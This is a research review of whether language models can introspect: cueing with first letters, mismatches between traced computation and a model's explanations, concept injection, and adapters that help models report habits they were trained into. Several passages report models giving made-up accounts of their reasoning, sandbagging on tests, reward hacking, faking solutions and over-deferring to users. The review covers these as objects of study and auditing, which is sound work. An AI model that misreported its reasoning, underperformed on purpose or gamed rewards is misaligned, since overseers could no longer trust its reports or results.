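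A model that recognises the answer to a reversed question may still have stored the fact in only one direction. Someone asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, with Oasis among the options, can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk. This takes only the forward association, from band to venue. Similarly, given Paris and the options France and Italy, the matrix could look up both capitals and pick the country that matched. Thinking might also help a model answer reverse questions by letting it propose candidates and check them.

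### What a first letter can bring back

Multiple-choice questions show the model the whole answer. A weaker hint, such as the answer's first letter, leaves the model to produce the rest, as when a friend prompts someone who has a word on the tip of their tongue. Two teams tried such hints on language models in late 2026.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words. They counted a word as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15–29% of the English words, depending on the model. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 further attempts.

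A model might also have succeeded simply by trying again. The researchers therefore compared the hint with 20 more attempts without one:

| Condition | English words recovered | Chinese words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter helped just as much with the English definitions that human annotators judged to have only one right answer. This suggests that it did more than settle which of several suitable words the experimenters wanted.

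The models might use the first letter to retrieve a word that the definition had already partly activated, or they might search through words beginning with "u" for one that fits. Xia and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving the first letter of a different real word that fitted the definition less well. The models produced that word 14–21% of the time, compared with 53–73% for the right word on the same definitions. When the two words fitted equally well, the models still produced the right one more often (62% to 33%). But this comparison used only 44 English definitions, and the difference did not appear in Chinese. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a search.

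To find "unilateralism" by searching for its first letter and meaning, a model would need to have already learned the word and roughly what it means. But finding the word this way would not show that the model had stored a link from the definition to the word. The two explanations therefore differ more in how the letter helps the model find the word than in what the model knows.

Sok and colleagues tested models on facts instead of vocabulary. Giving 16 models the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors. The experiments also show that errors begin at the first token, where a model is most uncertain. It is much more certain afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer hints combined. In about two-fifths of that model's errors, the correct first token had been among its leading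 candidates, but the model produced a different one.

The first token of an answer is also a hint. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and adds that it starts with "P", a person who doesn't know may still guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They compared pairs of tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct token was not among its top candidates.

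Either token usually changed the model's answer, so a model will follow a wrong hint as well as a right one. But each of the four models was more confident in what it wrote after the correct token than after the wrong one in 60–67% of cases (chance is 50%). So the models had some information about the right answer beyond the hint, though often not much.

The models could rarely use their stored knowledge without help. Llama 3.1 8B improved little when it generated an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and kept the one with the highest confidence. It ranked the correct start above most alternatives, but usually below its original mistake.

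### Is "stored but inaccessible" the right description?

The cueing studies support the idea that many wrong answers don't come from plain ignorance, but they fit less well with the idea that the model stores a complete fact it can't access. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, another 20 attempts without any hint recovered about one in nine of the English words, so some words were unlikely to be produced but still accessible. Giving the first letter also recovered about half of the words that models had failed to recognise in a multiple-choice test. Recognition tests, hints and repeated attempts seem to measure degrees of knowledge rather than divide facts into stored and missing ones.

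A better description is that the weights favour the right answer, but favour another one more. They make "unilateralism" the most likely answer among words beginning with "u", but "isolationism" is more likely when any word is allowed. This explains why a small hint can help so much, and why a model can give the wrong answer even when it is more confident in the right start than in most wrong ones. The experiments don't show why the wrong answer is favoured. It might be more common in the training text, for example, or the weights might associate it more closely with the words in the question.

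The two cueing studies conflict on one point. Xia and colleagues also gave models the first letter or digit of the answer as a hint on 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. A correct hint recovered only 2.0% of the answers that models had recognised but not produced, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. They attribute this weak effect to models being able to work out such answers from the question. That is true of multiplication, but 210 of the 300 questions were about capitals and elements, which a model has to remember.

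These results may differ from Sok and colleagues' because the two teams asked differently. Sok and colleagues used a token as the hint, which is often several characters long and so usually reveals more than a single letter, although they found some benefit even from one-character tokens. They also started the model's answer with the hint, whereas Xia and colleagues described the hint in words after rejecting the model's first answer. Xia and colleagues' models had already failed 21 times, compared with once in Sok and colleagues' study, which left only the harder cases. Until someone tests both kinds of hint on the same questions, a model's failure to answer when given the first letter is weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

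People with a word on the tip of their tongue can usually say so. Xia and colleagues gave language models the option to reply that they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it. The models were about as likely to give this reply for words they couldn't recognise as for words they could. Some models hardly ever gave it, and others gave it almost every time. Across 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B gave it four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times.

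Measurements of a model were better than its own statements at predicting whether it would name a word. One useful predictor was how much its answers varied over 20 attempts, and a probe could predict failure before the model answered. But the best predictor was how often the other five models failed on the same word. So by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, even the probe gave no evidence of privileged access, because an observer who knew only how often other models failed on each word could make a better prediction.

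## Does a language model's account of its own reasoning match what it did?

Language models are poor at telling whether they know a word they can't produce. Explaining how they reached an answer may be even harder, because a model can follow a procedure without storing a description of it. To check an explanation against what the model did, researchers can trace a calculation and compare it with the model's account, or change something inside the model and see whether its account changes too.

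### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

To trace this sum, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using features that people can interpret more easily. They then worked backwards from the answer, 95, to find which features contributed to it and how strongly.

To learn what each feature responded to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. For example, a feature that responds whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

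The model's rough estimate and its exact last digit came from separate routes:

- **Rough size:** Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. That fed into a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the question's wording had not made the model switch to that method.

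The researchers also confirmed that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The feature is active in some text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

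The second network only approximates the model, so the trace may have missed something. But even if the model also carried a one, its explanation left out both routes the researchers found.

Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating it, much like turning the hand of a clock. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general method.

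### Do newer models explain their sums correctly?

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on a newer model by tracing a sum and then asking the model how it added. The nearest work is *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), which studied a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at several stages of fine-tuning. Probes could read from its activations whether a column of the sum involved a carry. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off inside the model, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. In the finished model, the more successful of two methods produced exactly the expected answer in 8 of 64 cases, and the other never did. The model may not add by carrying, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

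Carries matter more when the model writes them down. Dalton blocked the model from using particular statements in its written working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the finished model, blocking statements about carries had a larger effect than blocking randomly chosen ones. "I carried the one" could therefore be accurate when a model works out a sum on the page but false when it answers the same sum immediately.

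The reasoning a model writes out isn't always accurate either. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the square root of 0.64, did use the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and appeared from the trace to have guessed. When the user suggested an answer to a problem of this kind, the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

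### Putting a concept into a model's activations

Tracing one calculation takes a lot of work, and the trace may be incomplete. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, used a different method called concept injection. He changed what was going on inside a model, rather than trying to discover it, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

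To find the pattern of activations for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar prompts about other words. This leaves a list of numbers, called a concept vector, which he could add to the activations at one layer while the model processed a different prompt:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

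In this prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

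The table shows how it did under other conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | No false reports in 100 trials |
| Concept vector, with an invitation to name any concept if it detected nothing | Detected in 18% of 50 trials |
| Random vector, at four times the strength | Detected in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept vector, with unrelated questions whose answer is no | No increase in "yes" answers |

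The unrelated questions ruled out the possibility that an injected concept makes a model say yes to everything. The injection might still make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be one way to do that. But the detection rate barely changed when the model was invited to name any concept, which gave it another way to mention bread.

Most trials still failed. In one, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the answer, but the model did not report it. Concepts injected too strongly made the model write nonsense. The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

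In a related experiment, Lindsey misled Opus 4.1 about its own intentions. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

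The model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, whereas the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen relied only on what was in front of them. But the model's answer was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

Lindsey set four requirements for a report to count as introspective:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. Lindsey calls this grounding.
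- The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in that state, and not just put the state into words. Someone who says "love" on impulse has not necessarily noticed that they were thinking about love.

He acknowledged that his experiments provided only indirect evidence for the last requirement. He also warned that a model might embellish a correct report. For example, it might correctly report detecting an injected thought but also call the thought "overly intense", and the experiment could not show whether the model had any basis for that description.

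### Could the model be doing something simpler?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argued that researchers had been too quick to conclude that models can introspect. It proposed two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that they can.

The first condition is privileged access, which means that the model must use information about its internal states that nobody could get from the input alone. Singh and colleagues found that an influential test by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) fails this condition. The test gives a model sentences about everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then asks it to predict the labels of new sentences. Models do this well, which suggests that they can monitor their activations.

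Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict some of these labels from the embedding layer alone, before the model has processed any context. The classifier did as well as the models or better. Other labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical behaviour, so a model could predict them just by judging the behaviour. When the researchers shuffled the ethical judgments before training the probe, its output still depended on the activations but was no longer related to ethics. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

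A model could fail the shuffled test and still have access to some meaningful internal states, because the test requires it to report an arbitrary combination of its activations. But the classifier's success shows that models could have passed the original test without introspection.

In a similar test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), a prompt contradicts something a model knows, and the model has to predict how strongly each competing answer appears in its activations. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier just two words from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 49–53% of the time, compared with 39–47% for the models and about 33% for guessing. The comparison was unfair because the classifier had 450 training examples and the models only 30, but it does show that much of the answer can be predicted from the words alone.

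Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. Singh and colleagues object to it on the basis of their second condition, which they call second-order computation: a model must represent something about its own processing, such as "my activations were altered", and not merely react to it. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some size. The program might be right every time without monitoring itself.

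In Lindsey's experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that the change was internal. To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and filled the prompt with instructions such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. A model that detects changes to its activations should not report an injection in this condition.

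Several models mistook gaslighting for injection. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection when the researchers did nothing, but it reported one in 48.5% of gaslight trials and in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B made the same mistake.

The models did little better when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified real injections 40% of the time and mistook them for prompt manipulations 38% of the time. It did distinguish somewhat between injection and gaslight trials, reporting that nothing had happened in 22% of the former and 55% of the latter. But this may only mean that injections were more disruptive.

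Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude Opus 4.1, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. They conclude only that the existing experiments fail to establish introspection in models, not that models are incapable of it. Passing their test would not establish introspection either, since a model could learn to recognise the two kinds of interference without representing either as a fact about itself.

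Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that noticing an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. For anyone who wants to rely on a model's reports, the more practical lesson of the gaslight results is that a report that something unusual is happening may be well founded even when the model is guessing that someone has altered its activations.

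### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

The success rate for Opus 4.1 combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured them separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the concept | False reports without injection |
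|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When the models were wrong, their guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses were generally more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then make up what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

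Their controls also show that injection can easily produce false reports. At one setting where Qwen often detected injections, it also agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had been injected itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected.

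Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, which may be why models sometimes name the right concept. Two results fit this explanation. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less.

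However, that drop was clear only for injections at layer 50 or later. At layers 20–40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference. These include the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected for further study because Qwen's reports there were most specific to itself. Some information about the concept must have outlasted the injection, although the model might still have said it without recognising it.

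Zou and colleagues found that separate parts of a model control whether it reports a change and which location it reports. They gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one, if any, it was. The models picked the right token in 44–66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of trials without an injection.

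The researchers then found a group of 32 attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, that influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two other heads helped determine which token it named. The researchers combined outputs from two runs with injections at different tokens, taking the first group's output from one run and the second group's from the other. The model usually named the token from the run that supplied the second group's output. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model reported fewer changes, even though information about the injection's location was still available.

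The models could not find the right token when given random vectors, or when the concept's name was written there with nothing injected. So neither a general disturbance nor an odd word in the text can explain these reports. But Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in a preliminary test, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general.

### When a probe can tell and the model can't

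A model may fail to report a change because the change leaves no usable trace, or because the trace doesn't affect its answer. Probes can help distinguish these cases.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered. When we compare one altered run with one unaltered run, the models' answers identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, no better than chance. Yet in the two models with carefully adjusted injections, a probe identified altered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time but reported lower confidence when Ferrara altered its computation.

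*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked this gap through training. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B because its developers have released copies saved at different stages of training. The model read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers added a vector to its activations on the words of one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

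| Stage of training | Layer altered | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

A base model has not yet had the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Early in training, the probe could recover the information almost perfectly, but the model did not use it. After so little training, the model may not have been able to follow the question, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it lacked some special ability to look inward.

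The finished model's results are harder to explain that way, because it understood the question well enough to score 89.6% when the researchers altered layer 0, the first of 64. When they altered layer 6 instead, its score fell by more than half, while the probe still did well. Rubin and colleagues point out that a low score at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model is generally unable to locate changes. This may help explain why Ferrara found nothing, while Zou and colleagues, who chose the best layer and strength for each model, found a good deal in models of similar size.

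A high score can also mislead. Before training, a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, because a transformer passes traces of a large change on to later tokens whatever its weights are. The vector added here was four times as long as a typical activation vector, and a model could learn to detect such an obvious trace without having any wider access to its own workings.

The comparison also favours the probe, which trained on 288 labelled trials at a time while the model saw none.

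### Which reports are grounded in internal states?

A grounded report changes when the state it describes changes. By this standard, some reports of injected concepts are grounded, because models report an injection in some trials and rarely or never when no concept was injected, even though the text is identical. Reports of where a change occurred are also grounded, at least for large changes at favourable layers. A correctly named concept depends on the injection too, but it may show only that the injection influenced the model's choice of words.

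A grounded report can still be false. Opus 4.1's claim that it had meant to say "bread" depended on its earlier activations but was wrong about where the word came from. A report can also be true without being grounded, as in Lindsey's example of a model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so.

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the one, which is what a person would say but doesn't match the trace. Its account looks like a plausible reconstruction. Opus 4.1 also invented its reason for saying "bread", and Qwen invented its many apples. A single reply can contain both invented and grounded answers, all in the same confident tone.

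One reason for the difference may be that an injected concept is a single pattern, present at a known place while the model answers, whereas a method of addition is a series of steps spread over many layers. To describe the method, a model would have to keep track of how the steps fit together, which it doesn't have to do to learn to imitate human explanations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking a model's explanation by removing the stated cause of its answer and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers could also disable one of the routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, then ask it how it got its answer. If its explanation still described carrying the one, the explanation would not depend on how it had done the sum.

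## Can a model be trained to report what it has learned?

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations. Training a model on correct accounts of its own workings might lead to more accurate explanations. But models can sometimes describe what they have learned without this training, so researchers first need to find out what a model can report before the training.

### Habits that no training example describes

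In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples that showed a habit, such as taking risks, without naming it. They then asked the models about themselves, using questions that gave no clue to the habit. The models could often report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. Another learned to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word without using the word itself. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models' answers showed awareness of the learned behavior 100% of the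 time for risk, 82% for code and about 70% for the game.

A model's ability to report what it has learned may have a simple explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning often just adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A model pushed towards risk will choose gambles, and it will also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding a single vector to a model they hadn't fine-tuned.

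If this is right, the report is accurate because it has the same cause as the habit. But the model need not have noticed anything about its own behaviour, and Bozoukov and colleagues did not find a general ability to notice it. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced self-aware answers only 10–22% of the time.

Self-descriptions can also change back. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them more harmful, and as less harmful after further training largely reversed the change. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models fine-tuned on code than in those fine-tuned on trivia. A model can even report an arbitrary habit. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026),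 a model that had learned to start its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words could then answer "What will my first word likely be?"

### Can models report exact preferences?

A taste for risk is a single concept, so a model might report it just because it has been pushed towards that concept. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Self-Interpretability* by asking models for numbers. They adapted a method that Morris, one of the team, had used with people choosing rental homes.

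The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character weighed five features, such as ceiling height, with weights drawn at random from −100 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices for each character and worked out from those choices which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

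The models' reports correlated with the decision weights they were using at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, whose answers were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' decision weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't work out their preferences from their earlier choices, because they weren't shown those choices when asked to report their preferences.

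Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on choices made by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean's choice of cereal. The models had no special training on these characters, so they relied on their own ideas of what each one would like.

| Reports compared with the decision weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
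|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After training, the models were nearly as accurate as the people choosing rental homes, whose average correlation was 0.80. The improvement on new characters is the most useful result, because it shows report training can help with preferences nobody deliberately taught the model. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model might guess Jean Valjean's cereal preferences just as well, and some of the improvement might come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices might have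 separately taught the models to report matching numbers.

### Do models know themselves better than they know other models?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) looked for privileged access by asking 12 models to predict how often they would behave in a given way under different conditions, then comparing the predictions with what the models did. The study used nine tests of behaviour, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

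Even when the models had seen the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their own behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and 0.35 when the researchers averaged what the other models predicted about themselves. The models seemed to be describing how AI systems usually behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their choices with common theories about people. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it predicted less harmful behaviour.

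Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but not at other kinds. The training also changed their behaviour, so their new predictions partly described how they used to behave. Developers could measure the new behaviour and repeat the training, but that might change the behaviour again.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that some properties are easier to report because they are present in the activations when the model answers. Training can connect such a property to what the model says. But how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations isn't represented in any single conversation. It results from a procedure, like the chess program's early queen moves, so training can only store a statement about it in the model. This might explain why Plunkett and colleagues had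 more success, because a model has to use its decision weights every time it makes a choice.

### Learning to describe features

Researchers can also train a model to describe its activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used interpretability tools to supply the correct answers for training. One tool had split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into features, and a public database described what activates each one. For example, if a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".

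Each feature corresponds to a vector in the model's activations. Li and colleagues inserted this vector into a copy of the model where the numbers for a word would normally go, and fine-tuned the copy to produce the feature's description. They tested the copy on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. Another language model scored how closely each answer matched the description in the database, from 0 to 100.

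| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five settings | 40.1 |
| Description of the most similar feature in the training set | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 63.9 or 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score, and it did better than a model with almost nine times as many weights. However, the larger model uses longer vectors, and its score depended on how the researchers converted the vectors. It scored 63.9 when the conversion started from random numbers and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model under study, did as well as that model.

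So what helps is having similar activations, and a model's own activations are just the most convenient case. The task also differs from introspection in the usual sense, because the researchers handed the vector to the model instead of asking it to notice something in its own processing. (The larger model was acting as a verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations.)

The similarity greatly reduces the training data needed. With 1,024 features from each layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 54, which is 71% of its final score. Looking up the most similar known feature scored 58.5, but required the entire training set. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same sample as Llama, reached only 35% of its own final score. Since feature descriptions are expensive to produce, a developer could describe a small sample and have the model describe the rest.

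The scores measure agreement with the database, which contains mistakes. When Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, the trained model's descriptions did slightly better than those it had learned from.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effect of a hint. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and asked whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, its predictions were entirely correct 8.9% of the time, largely because it rarely predicted a change. Training raised this to 83.4%, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. This is a clearer advantage for self-explanation, although Qwen might have worked out what it would answer without the hint.

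### Accurate reports that bypass their subject

A model can learn to report its internal states accurately without basing its reports on those states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues trained small models to report how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. After ordinary training, the models reported this accurately on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's activation, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activity from other information, as an outside observer might. Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass".

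The researchers largely fixed the problem by setting the neuron to random values during part of the training and teaching the model to report those values. The model could no longer infer the answer from other information, so it had to use the neuron itself. Its reports then followed changes to the neuron much more closely and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali.

But the skill did not extend to neurons or layers that the researchers had left out of training. With a fixed amount of data, one model could learn to report about ten neurons, and more neurons required more data. A large model has far too many neurons to cover this way.

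This kind of shortcut can't explain how Plunkett and colleagues' models reported Macbeth's random preferences, because the question contained no clue to those preferences. It could explain the improvement on new characters, whose preferences a model can guess from the description of the choice.

### One add-on for many models

Developers usually don't know which habits a model has learned, so they can't train it on correct reports of them. They can give known habits to many copies of a model, teach those copies to report them, and hope the skill carries over to unknown habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Introspection Adapters*.

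Researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving most of them a habit of their own. One copy always chose the cheapest home, another brought up tidal pools whatever the subject, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then attached the same small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, to every copy and trained only those weights until the copies could name their habits when asked. Because the adapter was identical in every copy, differences between the answers had to come from the copies. A further round of training taught the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

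The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying habits, such as deferring too much to users. An AI agent investigated each model using one tool and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead is modest, and allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, but the researchers had not trained the adapter on these models or habits.

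Adapters work better in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, models with an adapter correctly named new examples of familiar kinds of habit 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

More variety in training also helps, up to a point. In the 14-billion-weight model, training on seven categories of habit instead of one raised success from 20.5% to 64.4% on similar habits. On AuditBench, success rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. An adapter is therefore much more reliable for the kinds of habit included in its training.

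Habits a model had before it was copied are also harder to report. An adapter learns from the differences between copies, so a habit they all share may look like normal behaviour. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues started with models that already had an AuditBench habit, such as faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and trained new adapters on copies of them. Without an adapter, the models never named the old habit. With one, they named it in 8–10% of their answers, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the habit after training the adapter.

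In another test, the adapter helped a model report many of its habits but not the aim behind them. The model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. This may be because the adapter had learned to name only one habit per model. The aim might also exist only as a pattern in the model's behaviour, with no statement of it to retrieve. However, the researchers had never directly taught the model one of the 16 habits, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of habits.

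Adapters also produce many false reports. When a model has none of the habits used in training, the adapter often makes it report one anyway. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something like this habit in 33% of their answers, but AuditBench models without the habit also did so in 15.8% of theirs. A developer can use such reports as leads, but would need to check them against the model's behaviour.

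### Changes nobody intended

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the developer only wanted to teach it an ordinary task. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that developers had shared online. They measured how willing each was, compared with its base model, to help with 13 categories of harmful request. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

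The table shows how often the answers were right for models and categories absent from training. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The "improved adapter" is the researchers' own design, which keeps the changes made by fine-tuning separate from the original model's activations.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
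| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Improved adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

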